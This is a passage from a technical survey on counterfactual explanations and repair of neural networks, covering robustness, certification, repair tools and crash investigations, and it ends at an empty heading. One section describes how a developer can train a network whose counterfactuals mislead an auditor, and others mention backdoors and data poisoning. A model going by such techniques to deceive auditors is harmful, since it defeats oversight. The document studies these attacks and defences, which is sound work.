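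A small sensor error can reverse a counterfactual explanation. Suppose a controller brakes at closing speeds up to 0.4 and from 0.6 upwards, but not in between. If it fails to brake at 0.49, the nearest compliant speed is 0.4, so the explanation is that the car was too fast. If the sensor reads 0.51 instead, an error of 0.02, the nearest compliant speed is 0.6, and the explanation is that the car was too slow.

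*Promoting Counterfactual Robustness through Diversity* (Leofante and Potyka, 2023) shows that any method that returns only the nearest counterfactual can give very different answers for two nearly identical inputs about halfway between two boundaries. A better solver would not help, because both answers are correct. The paper considers reporting every counterfactual whose distance from the input exceeds the smallest such distance by at most ε. The nearest counterfactual for one failing input is then also on the list for any other failing input less than ε/2 away, because moving the input by that much adds at most ε/2 to the old counterfactual's distance and takes at most ε/2 off the smallest distance. With ε = 0.04, the list for an input of 0.49 contains both 0.4 and 0.6, which are 0.09 and 0.11 away.

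Such a list is usually infinite, so Leofante and Potyka approximate it:

1. Take the examples in the dataset that have the desired output and sort them by distance from the input.
2. Keep only the nearest ones.
3. Go through these in order, and keep an example only if it lies in a sufficiently different direction from those already chosen.
4. Move each remaining example back towards the input until it is just past the boundary.

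They compared this with DiCE, which uses gradients to search for a set of close but varied counterfactuals. Each method returned at most five. When the input changed slightly, the average L1 distance between the old and new sets was 0.21 for their method and 0.33 for DiCE on diabetes data, and 0.88 and 1.73 on online news data. On the diabetes data, their method took 0.02 seconds and DiCE took 73 seconds. Removing step 4 made the counterfactuals for the diabetes data more varied, raising the average distance between them from 1.39 to 1.71, but also put them further from the input.

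Even a varied set of counterfactuals can be selective. For example, a supplier that has found fifty valid counterfactuals could publish only the five that attribute the violation to the weather. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) finds that such selection is hard to detect, even for an auditor who knows the whole procedure. Valid counterfactuals already differ in distance, plausibility and the number of changed inputs, and these differences are often larger than the effect of the selection. The paper therefore recommends standardised, reproducible procedures instead of later detection. A team should fix the distance measure, the inputs that may change, the number of counterfactuals and the diversity threshold before the search, and save the random seed so that others can reproduce the set.

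### Training the network again

A counterfactual may also depend on accidents of training. Black, Fredrikson and colleagues (2021), in *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models*, trained a network on each of six tables of medical and credit data and computed counterfactuals for it. For each table they then trained 100 more networks from different random starting weights, and another 100 from the same starting weights but with one training example removed. The table shows how often the new networks rejected the old counterfactuals, meaning that they no longer gave the desired output. The first three columns of figures are for a search that minimises L2 distance, and the last three are for the same search followed by Black and colleagues' own method, Stable Neighbor Search (SNS):

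| Data | One example removed | New starting weights | Distance | SNS, one example removed | SNS, new starting weights | SNS, distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 36% | 56% | 4.49 | 0% | 6% | 6.23 |
| Seizures | 64% | 77% | 8.23 | 2% | 13% | 9.60 |
| Heart traces (CTG) | 48% | 49% | 0.06 | 0% | 0% | 0.21 |
| Warfarin doses | 35% | 30% | 0.54 | 0% | 0% | 0.90 |
| Home equity credit (HELOC) | 55% | 61% | 0.11 | 0% | 0% | 1.71 |
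| Taiwanese credit | 27% | 72% | 2.65 | 0% | 4% | 4.68 |

On the seizure data, another common search did even worse, with 94 percent of its counterfactuals failing after either change.

Distance from the original input is, on its own, a poor guide to choosing a reliable counterfactual. It accounted for 17 percent of the variation in failure rates on the HELOC data and at most 6 percent on the other datasets. In a linear model, going further past the boundary always makes the counterfactual safer, but a deep network's boundary has many pieces, and moving away from one can lead towards another. If the controller above also failed at speeds over 0.7, raising the speed from 0.6 to 0.69 would move the input away from one failing region and almost into the next.

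Black and colleagues found that a better guide is the Lipschitz constant, the largest rate at which a function's output changes with distance within a region. They prove that if retraining changes only the output layer's weights, the network's average gradient around a point can change by at most an amount proportional to the Lipschitz constant of the layers below. The gradient determines the direction of the nearby boundary, so a low constant means that this retraining cannot turn the boundary much.

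The toy car shows how a steep lower layer makes a counterfactual more sensitive to changes in the output weights. At the counterfactual (0.7, 0.3, 0.8), the network's two ReLUs give 0.4 and 0.8, and the output weights 2 and −1 combine these into 0, which is on the boundary. If retraining lowers both output weights by 0.01, the output becomes 1.99 × 0.4 − 1.01 × 0.8 = −0.012. A second network computes the same function with a lower layer ten times as steep, so its ReLUs give 4 and 8, and its output weights are 0.2 and −0.1. Lowering these weights by 0.01 gives 0.19 × 4 − 0.11 × 8 = −0.12, which is ten times as far below the boundary.

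SNS is only loosely based on the proof, which doesn't cover changes to the lower layers or bound how often counterfactuals fail. It starts from an existing counterfactual and searches nearby for a point where the network's output is high on average along a straight line from the all-zero input to that point. This favours points where the network is confident and its output rises gradually. SNS works very well on these data, but on HELOC it returned counterfactuals about 15 times as far from the original.

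Whether instability matters depends on what the explanation is for. A counterfactual that fails after retraining from a new random start can still be true of the network in the car that crashed, which may be all an investigator needs. An engineer who wants to learn something for the next version should train several networks from different random starts and keep only the explanations that hold for most of them.

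### Certifying robustness to changed weights

Testing a counterfactual on even a hundred retrained networks leaves other possible networks untested. Jiang and colleagues instead consider every network whose weights and biases each differ from the original's by at most δ. They call a counterfactual Δ-robust if all of these networks give the desired output for it, where Δ is the set of permitted changes.

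To check this, they use an interval abstraction, which replaces each weight w with the interval from w − δ to w + δ and computes the range of possible outputs. Let δ be 0.01 for the toy car, and let only its five existing weights vary. At a glare of 0.8, the first ReLU gives between 0.99 × 0.7 − 1.01 × 0.3 = 0.390 and 1.01 × 0.7 − 0.99 × 0.3 = 0.410, and the second gives between 0.792 and 0.808. The lowest possible output is therefore

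1.99 × 0.390 − 1.01 × 0.808 ≈ −0.04,

and the highest is about 0.04. Some networks in this range don't brake, so the counterfactual isn't robust. At a glare of 0.75 the output lies between 0.01 and 0.09, so all of them brake. The original failing input needs the same check, because a network that already brakes there leaves nothing to explain. Its output lies between −0.14 and −0.06, so every network in the range fails there.

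For larger networks, Jiang and colleagues widen each inequality in the mixed-integer encoding by δ, and a solver then finds the lowest possible output. They use two values of δ. The larger is the biggest change in any weight when they continue training the network on new data. The smaller is the lowest δ for which the resulting counterfactuals remain valid on a set of retrained networks.

They tested networks with two hidden layers of 6 to 20 neurons. These are some of the results for the HELOC data, where the second column covers 15 retrained networks:

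| Method | Valid after retraining | Certified for larger δ | L1 distance | Outlier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact search for nearest input | 22% | 0% | 0.014 | 1.40 |
| ROAR | 100% | 100% | 0.454 | 6.94 |
| ST-CE | 100% | 0% | 0.078 | 1.04 |
| Exact search, robust to smaller δ | 100% | 0% | 0.031 | 1.94 |
| Exact search, robust to larger δ | 100% | 100% | 0.049 | 3.04 |
| Nearest real example robust to larger δ | 100% | 100% | 0.150 | 1.13 |

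The exact search does badly after retraining because its counterfactuals lie exactly on the decision boundary. Requiring robustness fixes this and keeps the distance modest, but makes the counterfactuals less plausible. Restricting the search to real examples restores plausibility but triples the distance. ST-CE's counterfactuals all remained valid after every retraining even though none was certified, so the certificate is stricter than necessary for these retrained networks.

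Certification is also slow. For 20 inputs from HELOC and the larger δ, the exact search took 19 seconds and the search through real examples took 11 minutes. The problem is NP-complete, and a network that processes camera images is thousands of times larger than the one used for HELOC.

The certificate also doesn't cover networks outside the chosen range, and training from scratch can change the weights by any amount. Even reordering a network's neurons can produce a very different list of weights without changing the function it computes. *Robust to Which Model Change?* (2026) tested six robust methods and two ordinary ones under eight kinds of model change, and found that their ranking depends on the kind of change. A team should therefore test methods under the kind of retraining it does. Some newer methods use probabilities instead of worst-case guarantees. For example, Duell and Fan's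 *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes* (2026) looks for counterfactuals on which the prediction is confident and varies little across plausible models.

### Networks trained to mislead

A dishonest developer can train a network whose counterfactuals mislead an auditor, as Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) showed in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*. In their scenario, a lender wants to favour men while appearing to treat both sexes equally. The auditor runs a standard search and finds that rejected men and women need changes of about the same size to get a loan. But if the lender first adjusts a man's data slightly, for example by changing his age by half a year, the same search finds a much smaller change that would get him the loan.

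The trick works because a gradient search can get stuck. Slack and colleagues first train the network together with a small adjustment to the inputs, so that the network stays accurate and approves the adjusted applications. They then train it further so that searches from the unadjusted data end at distant counterfactuals, about equally far away for both groups, while searches from the adjusted data end nearby.

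They tried this with four search methods, on German credit data and on data used to predict violent crime in US communities. With the method of Wachter and colleagues on the crime data, the average distance was about 35 for both groups, and the adjustment reduced it to 1.8 for the favoured group, a factor of 20. Across all eight combinations of method and dataset, the factor ranged from 1.8 to 20.1. Accuracy fell by at most 3.3 percentage points. The plausibility check wouldn't have helped much either, since the misleading counterfactuals were about as close to real data as ordinary ones.

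A supplier of braking networks could in principle do the same. An investigator using the standard search would then conclude that the car would have braked only with far less glare, and that no lens hood could have prevented the crash, even though a small reduction in glare would have been enough.

Slack and colleagues tested some defences on the crime data. Starting the search from a randomly disturbed copy of the input reduced the factor from 20.1 to 1.2, and the manipulated network's accuracy fell to 75 percent. When the search started from a completely random point, the factor was 4.3. Letting the search change fewer inputs also weakened the manipulation. They also recommend smaller networks, but a caption in the paper contradicts the text about whether bias is harder or easier to detect in smaller networks.

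Later work has focused more on finding further weaknesses than on testing defences. *The Effect of Data Poisoning on Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) shows that adding a small share of harmful training examples moves counterfactuals significantly further from the original input, and leaves defences to future research. Leofante and Potyka's varied sets of explanations should make it harder to hide a nearby counterfactual, but they tested this method only on ordinary networks.

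For small networks, an exact search is probably the best defence, because it can't get stuck at a distant counterfactual when a closer one exists. If a supplier claims that the nearest compliant input is 0.3 away, a verifier can prove the claim or find a closer input. For large networks, a standardised search makes selective reporting harder, but it also lets a dishonest developer train the network against that search. One solution is to publish the procedure and let the auditor choose the random starting points after the developer has handed over the final network.

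### Whether people are helped

A counterfactual can pass every technical check and still not help its reader. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that only 7 percent of papers proposing counterfactual methods include any user evaluation.

In one study, 236 participants estimated house prices with the help of an AI model. One group got no explanation, one got scores for the importance of each feature, one got ordinary counterfactuals, and one got interval counterfactuals, which give a range of values for each feature. For the toy car, an interval counterfactual would be that it brakes at any glare up to 0.8 if speed and distance stay the same.

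When participants could see the model's prediction, those with interval counterfactuals estimated the true price significantly better than those without an explanation. Ordinary counterfactuals gave no significant improvement (p = 0.079). In the next task, participants predicted the model's output, and none of the explanations helped. This task is the closest to what a safety engineer needs, which is to know what the network will do.

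The group with interval counterfactuals also chose to rely on the model more often, although this effect disappeared when the study hid three of the ten features. Relying on the model was sensible here, because participants usually made larger errors on their own. If the network were faulty, it would be dangerous for people to trust it more without being better able to predict its behaviour. Only the comparison with no explanation was significant, not the differences between the types of explanation, so the results do not support the abstract's claim that they "clearly show the superiority" of interval explanations over the other types.

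People can misjudge how well they understand a model. Röber and colleagues report that participants in earlier studies fairly consistently rated counterfactuals as useful, but their measured understanding improved in only some of the studies. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) describes an experiment in which counterfactuals improved people's predictions of a model's decisions but did not reliably increase their confidence. In a study of loan decisions, *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), counterfactuals generally reduced participants' understanding of the information on the screen.

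None of these studies tested engineers diagnosing a safety violation. Researchers could do so by planting a known fault in a controller, giving counterfactuals to half of the engineers, and measuring how long each group takes to find the fault and how often each group blames the wrong cause.

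## Using counterfactuals to debug and repair a network

A counterfactual that passes these checks explains one failure of one network. To fix the network, an engineer has to find which other failures share the cause, locate a part of the network where a change would help, make the change, verify the result and test what else the change affected.

### Grouping failures with a common cause

Testing a neural network on camera images can produce thousands of errors, too many to explain one at a time. *Supporting Safety Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Automated Debugging and Repair* (Fahmy, 2023) presents several ways to group the misread images and tests these methods on seven automotive networks, including ones that detect where a person is looking or how their head is turned.

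One of the tools, HUDD, computes a heatmap for each failing image, showing how much each neuron contributed to the output. It then clusters images with similar heatmaps. An engineer looks through a cluster for what its images have in common, such as a head turned far to one side. HUDD then selects more images that resemble the cluster and adds them to the training data. Another tool, SAFE (unrelated to the image generator of the same name by Samadi and colleagues), doesn't need access to the network's neurons. It clusters images using features from a separate, already trained network.

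A third tool, SEDE, turns a cluster into a written description. It uses a simulator to generate images similar to those in the cluster, some that the network gets wrong and some that it gets right. A rule learner then expresses the difference between the two groups as conditions on the simulator's settings. DeCaF's success assertions have the same form but describe when a system should pass. Fahmy applied SEDE to 26 clusters from three networks.

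Fahmy deliberately introduced failures with known causes to test whether clusters match causes. Some combinations of feature extraction and clustering achieved an average purity above 90 percent, meaning that nearly all images in a cluster had the same cause. Some of these combinations also covered more than 90 percent of the introduced causes.

Fahmy calls the groups "root cause clusters", but similar heatmaps don't prove a common cause. The images in a group might all show a turned head because the same person appears in them, and the network might be failing on that person's glasses. Counterfactuals can test this. If the turned head is the cause, turning it back in the simulator should correct the network's output for most of the images.

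An engineer can also group failures by the change that prevents them. Suppose the car that fails in glare or with mud on its lens has 200 recorded failures. Removing the glare prevents 150 of them, cleaning the lens prevents another 30, and the remaining 20 need both changes. A lens hood alone would therefore leave 50 failures.

### Locating the fault inside the network

Sun, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Causality-Based Neural Network Repair*, use interventions on neurons to decide which weights to change. Their tool, CARE, works as follows:

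1. Fix one hidden neuron at a chosen value, run the network on many sampled inputs and average a measure of the fault. For a safety specification, the measure is the score of the desired output. Repeat this for every hidden neuron.
2. Keep the 10 percent of neurons that contribute most to the fault.
3. Search for better weights for these neurons with particle swarm optimisation. Twenty candidate sets of weights start at the original values. Each one moves partly towards the best set it has found itself and partly towards the best set that any candidate has found.
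4. Score each candidate by (1 − α) × violation rate + α × (1 − accuracy), where a lower score is better and α sets how much accuracy matters.
5. Stop when the specification appears to hold, after ten rounds without improvement, or after 100 rounds. Reject the result if accuracy has dropped by more than 3 percent.

Sun and colleagues tested CARE on three ACAS Xu networks, each of which violated one property. For each network, they sampled 10,000 counterexamples and 10,000 inputs that it handled correctly. After the repair, the networks failed on 0.65, 0 and 0.01 percent of the counterexamples, respectively, and on none of the other inputs. Each repair took between three and nine minutes.

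They also ran the same search on neurons chosen in other ways. The table shows the share of violations that each version removed:

| Violated property | CARE | Neurons with the largest gradients | Random neurons | All neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 100% | 92.5% | 64.4% | 74.9% |
| Seventh | 99.99% | 14.5% | 6.6% | 90.7% |
| Eighth | 99.4% | 0.04% | 2.1% | 57.1% |

This is good evidence that CARE chooses useful neurons. The comparison with changing all neurons is less informative, because Sun and colleagues allowed no extra time for that search, which is much larger.

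The results don't prove that the repaired networks are safe. For the eighth property, 65 of the 10,000 counterexamples still violate it, and even the perfect result for the second property comes from testing only a sample. CARE also tests one neuron at a time, so it can miss neurons that compensate for each other, the problem Mueller describes.

A neuron with a large effect on the output also isn't necessarily at fault. The toy car has two hidden neurons, one for s − d and one for glare. Ranking them by effect would put the glare neuron last, just as ranking the inputs by sensitivity put glare last.

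Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*, report that their tool, SHARPEN, is up to 5.78 percent better than CARE at making networks resist adversarial examples. SHARPEN estimates how much each neuron contributes to the wrong output. They tested it on adversarial examples, unfair decisions and backdoors (hidden triggers that an attacker has trained into a network), but not on safety specifications. To locate a backdoor, SHARPEN compares the faulty network with a clean one, which an engineer with an ordinary design fault usually doesn't have. Vares and Johnson (2025), in *Causality-Driven Neural Network Repair*, point out that causal repair has no standard benchmark, which makes it hard to compare such tools.

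### Repairing the braking network

In the toy car, the glare counterfactual suggests changing how strongly glare affects the output. We can do this by putting an adjustable weight w before the glare term:

y = 2·ReLU(s − d) − w·ReLU(g).

The original network has w = 1. At the failing input (0.7, 0.3, 0.9) the output is 0.8 − 0.9w, so the car brakes if w ≤ 0.889. An engineer who wants to change the network as little as possible might choose w = 0.88, which makes the car brake in a replay of the incident.

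However, a verifier searches all of X and returns (0.6, 0.4, 1), where y = 0.4 − 0.88 = −0.48. The car still fails on 3.3 percent of X, down from 5.6 percent before the repair. The repair fixed the case the engineer knew about but left more than half of the failures in place, although they all have the same cause.

The new counterexample requires w ≤ 0.4. With w = 0.4, the lowest output anywhere in X is 0.4 − 0.4 = 0, so the verifier can prove the specification and the repair is complete.

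Counterexample-guided repair alternates between changing the network to handle all counterexamples found so far and using a verifier to search for a new one. *SpecRepair* works this way.

The engineer could also have left w at 1 and raised the other output weight from 2 to 5. The car would then make the same braking decisions as with w = 0.4, because multiplying both output weights by 2.5 doesn't change whether y is negative. A successful repair therefore doesn't show that the weight it changed was the one at fault.

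### Whether the repair loop ends

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, proved that the loop always ends if the output is linear in the inputs, the region X is bounded and has flat sides, and the verifier always returns the worst counterexample. The worst counterexample is then always at a corner of X, and X has finitely many corners, so the loop eventually runs out of new counterexamples. They proved the same for a single ReLU neuron when X is a box.

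The toy network is linear throughout X, a box with eight corners, so its repair loop must end. One could also skip the loop and require the car to brake at all eight corners, which gives w ≤ 0.4 immediately. Boetius and colleagues used this shortcut on linear models that look up database entries. Under the stricter of two specifications, it repaired 72 percent of the models, compared with 58 percent for *SpecRepair*.

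In a deep network, the worst counterexample can lie anywhere inside X, and it can move whenever the weights change. Boetius and colleagues constructed a network with an unbounded input region for which the loop never ends, because the counterexamples and the weights keep growing. For deep networks with bounded input regions, such as those for ACAS Xu, they could neither prove that the loop always ends nor find a case where it doesn't.

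They also showed that the loop can run forever, even on a very simple model, if the verifier is free to return any counterexample. Suppose a model computes θ − x, its output must not be negative for any x between 0 and 1, and the repair keeps θ as small as possible. The correct repair is θ = 1. But if the verifier returns x = 1/6, then 1/4, then 3/10 and so on, always below 1/2, each repair raises θ only to the latest counterexample, so θ never reaches 1/2 and the loop never ends.

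In experiments on ACAS Xu and handwritten digit networks, Boetius and colleagues found that repair was usually faster when the verifier stopped at the first counterexample. Searching for the worst counterexample often meant fewer repair rounds, but each round took longer. On the digit networks, they also saved a lot of time by using a falsifier first and calling the verifier only when the falsifier found no more counterexamples.

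A small repair may not exist. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) studies whether changing at most k parameters can make a network meet its specification. This appears to be harder than verification, because the new parameters must work for every input, although the paper only conjectures that its bounds on the difficulty are tight. It also notes that repair tools typically search over continuous weights and round them afterwards. If the toy car's hardware rounded 0.4 up to 0.41, the car would fail again at (0.6, 0.4, 1), so the verifier has to check the rounded network.

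### Repairing the early layers

Some repair methods guarantee that the new network meets its specification over a whole region. Earlier ones did this by requiring each ReLU to stay either on or off throughout the region, which makes the network linear there. A solver can then compute new weights, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis*, report that for a region with 16 dimensions, the best earlier method took more than 10,000 seconds and 200 gigabytes of memory. These methods are also limited to changing the last few layers, where large changes can damage the network's ordinary performance.

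Their own tool, ProRepair, changes the early layers instead. It first looks for the preimage, the set of internal values that the later layers turn into a correct output. The toy car's last layer computes 2h₁ − h₂, where h₁ and h₂ are the values of the two hidden neurons, so the preimage contains all pairs with h₂ ≤ 2h₁. The failing input produces (0.4, 0.9), which lies outside the preimage.

Computing the exact preimage of a deep network is intractable, so ProRepair approximates part of it with a box. For the toy car, one suitable box has h₁ between 0.2 and 1 and h₂ between 0 and 0.4. ProRepair then adjusts the early layers to move the internal values towards the box. In the toy car, multiplying the glare by 0.4 before it enters its ReLU puts every input in X inside the box. If a verifier can't yet prove that the repair works for a region, ProRepair splits the region in two and continues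 with each part.

ProRepair repaired all 36 networks with safety violations in the tests, while the best earlier method repaired 8. It also handled regions with 18 times as many dimensions. Ma and colleagues say that it preserves the network's performance when it repairs individual inputs, but this is much easier than repairing whole regions. The verifier also limits how large the network can be. Ma and colleagues estimate that verifiers based on approximate bounds can handle around 100,000 neurons, while verifiers that always give a definite answer can handle only hundreds.

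### What else the repair changes

Even a proven repair can cause new problems, because the specification doesn't cover inputs outside X. The original toy car brakes when s − d is at least half the glare, but with w = 0.4 this threshold drops to a fifth of the glare. If we count all possible inputs equally, the share on which the car brakes rises from 29 to 41 percent. More than nine tenths of the inputs on which it newly brakes are outside X.

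For example, at (0.8, 0.6, 0.9) the car with the repaired network brakes for an obstacle that is still fairly far away. This might be sensible, or it might cause a rear-end collision. The engineer should therefore compare the old and new networks on ordinary driving data, and ideally write another specification for when the car must not brake.

CARE's tests on unfair decisions show the same trade-off. Sun and colleagues repaired networks trained on income, credit and bank data. CARE's main advantage in these tests was a smaller loss of accuracy, at most 3.2 percentage points with the neurons it selected, compared with up to 19 points with randomly selected neurons. But random selection removed more of the unfairness in four of the six cases.

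### Repairing a controller over a whole run

The repaired car also has to avoid the obstacle over a whole run. Suppose it starts at (0.7, 0.3, 0.9) again, and braking still lowers the speed by 0.1 per step. It brakes on the first five steps, but then its speed is so low that the glare term dominates again. It brakes only once more and hits the obstacle at a closing speed of 0.1, down from 0.4 before the repair. None of the car's decisions violates the specification, which applies only at closing speeds of 0.6 or more.

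*Causal Repair of Learning-enabled Cyber-physical Systems* looks for the decisions that caused a failed run and replaces them. It treats the controller as a black box:

1. Divide the possible inputs and outputs into small cells, and record which output cell the controller chooses for each input cell.
2. Check in a simulator that this simplified controller fails in the same way as the original. If it doesn't, use smaller cells.
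3. Treat each input cell as a variable whose value is the chosen output, and search for a minimal set of outputs whose replacement prevents the failure. The paper uses an older version of Halpern and Pearl's definition to decide whether this set is an actual cause.
4. Build the new outputs into the controller.

Changing one decision is enough to prevent the toy car's collision. Just before the collision, the car is at (0.1, 0.01, 0.9) and doesn't brake. If it brakes there, it stops 0.01 short of the obstacle.

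The paper reports successful repairs of learned controllers on mountain car, a standard test problem in which a car with a weak engine has to roll backwards to gain speed before it can climb a steep hill. If the search finds a cause, the repaired controller is guaranteed to succeed on that run. If it finds none, the method gives a statistical level of confidence that the controller didn't cause the failure, which could help an engineer decide whether to examine another component. Both the guarantee and the confidence level assume an exact simulator without randomness.

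The guarantee covers only the run under investigation. If the toy car starts at a distance of 0.29 instead of 0.3, it never reaches the state where the engineer changed its decision, and it again hits the obstacle at 0.1.

*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) addresses this limitation with ReachECO, a tool that repairs a controller for a whole set of starting states. The controller divides the possible states into cells and takes the same action everywhere in a cell. For each step, ReachECO computes a set that contains every state the system could reach, and possibly some it couldn't. If some of these states lead to a collision, ReachECO looks for other actions that avoid it. If there are none, it goes back a step and tries again. A solver then looks for one controller that satisfies all the requirements found so far, and ReachECO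 checks the new controller from the earliest step that the change affects.

Kresse and colleagues prove that this procedure always ends, since there are finitely many cells and actions to try, but it may end without a repair. If it returns a controller as safe, no run from the chosen starting states can reach an unsafe state within the time covered by the proof.

They tested ReachECO on three control problems. In one, where a car follows another that drives at constant speed, ReachECO repaired all five controllers and proved them safe for an unlimited time. Given only that a collision was unsafe, and trying only full braking as an alternative, it took 19 seconds on average and changed about 13 percent of the cells. Retraining the controllers for another 200,000 steps with a different method took longer, and none of them became completely safe even in tests. After ReachECO's repairs, the average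 reward, which measures how well a controller does its task, rose from 2,434 to 3,861.

In another problem, a controller caused no unsafe behaviour in 1,000 simulated runs, but the verifier couldn't prove it safe. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds and obtained a proof. Kresse and colleagues acknowledge that the original controller may have had a rare fault that the simulations missed, or may have been safe all along. The verifier includes some states that the real system can't reach, so a failed proof doesn't show that the controller was faulty.

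This is a strong result, but all three systems are small, with only a few state variables, and the search takes a lot of computation when a collision originates many steps earlier. The controllers are also a special kind that engineers can convert exactly into digital circuits, which lets ReachECO add a patch that changes only the decisions in the selected cells. An ordinary ReLU network has no such cells, and changing one of its weights can affect decisions far from the failure, as it did in the toy car.

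## Using counterfactual evidence after an incident

Repairing a network too soon can destroy the evidence of why it failed. Lowering the weight on glare from 1 to 0.88 makes the toy car brake at (0.7, 0.3, 0.9), where it originally failed. If the manufacturer installs this repair before an investigator replays the crash, the investigator will see the car brake and may wrongly conclude that the network was not at fault.

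### Preserving and reproducing the incident

*Actual Causality Canvas* (Ibrahim, Klesel and colleagues) calls a system accountable if it can help answer questions about the actual cause of an event. Answering them takes evidence, usually logs, and a way to reason from the evidence to a cause. For a neural network, the evidence should include the exact weights, the inputs, any random seeds and the software around the network. The investigator also needs a simulation and, before changing anything in it, has to check that it reproduces the event, such as a crash. If the unchanged rerun doesn't end in a crash, a changed rerun without one doesn't show that the change would have prevented the original crash.

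An incomplete record still supports some conclusions:

| Missing | What an investigator can still find out | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Exact weights | Whether other versions of the network fail on the same input | Whether a change would have made this network respond differently |
| Precise inputs | Whatever holds for every input that fits the log | Anything that differs between those inputs |
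| Random seeds | How often the violation occurs with and without a factor | Whether this particular run would have gone otherwise |
| Surrounding software | How the network responds on its own | How the whole system would have acted |
| Faithful simulation | What the network would have decided at one moment | Whether the harm would still have followed |

The weights of a similar network are a poor substitute for the original ones, since leaving out even one training example can invalidate a counterfactual, as Black and colleagues showed. An easy precaution is to store a cryptographic hash of the weights with every log. The hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any weight changes, so investigators can later use it to check whether the preserved network is the one that was running.

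Imprecise inputs can be less of a problem. Suppose the toy car's log rounds each input to two decimal places, so each true value may differ from the logged one by up to 0.005. The output was then between −0.125 and −0.075, so the network certainly failed. At a glare of 0.78, the car would have braked for any speed and distance within the rounding error. If the log keeps only one decimal place, the output could have been between −0.35 and 0.15, so the log doesn't even establish that the network failed. A verifier can compute such ranges for a real network.

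A simulation can reproduce a crash for the wrong reason. In the toy car's whole run, the car hits the obstacle at a closing speed of 0.4 with glare and stops in time without it. If the simulator's brakes are half as strong as the real ones, the simulated car hits the obstacle with or without glare. An investigator who accepted any crash as a match would conclude that the glare made no difference. Comparing impact speeds would reveal the error, because the simulated car hits at 0.5 instead of 0.4. Testing the simulator on recorded trips where the alternative really occurred, in this case trips without glare, is also worthwhile.

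Someone has to decide in advance what to record. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest drawing up a causal model of likely misbehaviour and monitoring its variables, but this doesn't help with failures nobody expected. Investigators can also build the causal model after the incident from the existing records, but they can't recover values that nobody logged.

### Explanation, prevention and responsibility

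People who ask why a car crashed may want to know what the network responded to, what would have prevented the harm, or who is accountable. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish goals like these and recommend a different causal query for each.

To explain the network's decision, Ibrahim and colleagues would ask why it did one thing instead of another. For the toy car, a glare of 0.8 answers this question but doesn't prevent the crash. Preventing it requires a change that works over the whole run, such as removing the glare entirely or adding an emergency brake that doesn't use the network. They would also list causes that could have produced the harm but didn't on this occasion, such as mud on the lens, even if the lens was clean that day.

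For liability, Ibrahim and colleagues look for causes that involve people, including things people failed to do. In one of their examples, the mid-air collision near Überlingen, an investigator could ask whether the air traffic controller's failure to use a mobile phone was a cause. The model can also include contractual duties, such as a sensor manufacturer's duty to tell a drone's administrator about a corrected software library. They also use the degree of responsibility to compare several causes, but this number doesn't measure blame. Glare can have a degree of 1, for example, but someone still has to establish who had a duty to protect the camera from it.

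### Choosing the alternative

Each of these inquiries compares what happened with something that didn't happen, and the choice of comparison can decide the result. Suppose an automated car travels at 10 metres per second (36 km/h), a pedestrian steps out 12 metres ahead, and the car hits her. Would a careful human driver have done better? If the brakes slow the car by 8 metres per second every second, the answers are:

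| Human driver | Result |
|---|---|
| Reacts after 0.5 seconds | Stops 0.75 metres short |
| Reacts after 1 second | Hits her at 8.2 metres per second |
| Reacts after 1.5 seconds | Hits her at 10 metres per second |
| Reacts after 1 second, but had already slowed to 7 metres per second | Stops 1.9 metres short |

Using the same physics, a manufacturer could choose the second driver and say that the crash was unavoidable for a human, while the pedestrian's lawyer could choose the fourth and argue that a careful driver slows down where people might step out.

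Changing the input, for example by giving the pedestrian a lighter coat, shows what the network depends on, but not that she should have dressed differently. Replacing the network with the previous release can show that an update introduced the fault. If every available network fails on the scene, the task may be hard, or the whole industry may have neglected scenes of that kind.

The choice of comparison driver was at issue after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez. According to Visual Expert, a consultant's website, they shouldn't have, because some normal drivers would not have avoided the collision either. That is relevant if she should be compared with a normal driver. But a safety driver's job is to watch an unproven system, so a prosecutor could reasonably compare her with someone who watched the road throughout.

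### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her too, then pulled forward about 20 feet with her underneath. According to Cruise, the car had classified the collision as a side impact.

Cruise says its car "unavoidably struck her", which means that no action open to the car would have avoided hitting her. Whether this is true may depend on when the alternative action begins. A car that first reacts when a person lands in its lane has little time, and would have more if it had slowed down on seeing the collision in the next lane.

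The dragging is a separate harm with its own counterfactual. Carrier Management (2024) reports the main findings of the engineering consultancy Exponent, which investigated the technical causes. Because of a location error, the car didn't register that it was already in the lane next to the kerb. A camera on its left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but didn't classify or track them. Exponent found no fault in the sensors or the maintenance.

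Exponent compared the car with "an alert and attentive human driver", who would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on. This comparison is convincing because it doesn't depend on fractions of a second. It supports the conclusion that the dragging was avoidable, but it doesn't show whether a human would have avoided the first impact.

It also doesn't show which software error was responsible. An engineer would have to rerun the original software with the collision type, the location and the tracking of the legs corrected one at a time, and then in combination in case any one of the errors was enough on its own. These reruns require the software from the day of the crash, and Cruise has since updated it.

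Cruise also hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review how the company had dealt with regulators afterwards. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, notes that the firm's clients included both Cruise and GM. The firm's report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but contains nothing about GM's. This shows why an outside investigator should be able to choose which alternatives to test, as well as check the ones the company chose, though it doesn't make Exponent's findings wrong.

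### The attack on Hugging Face

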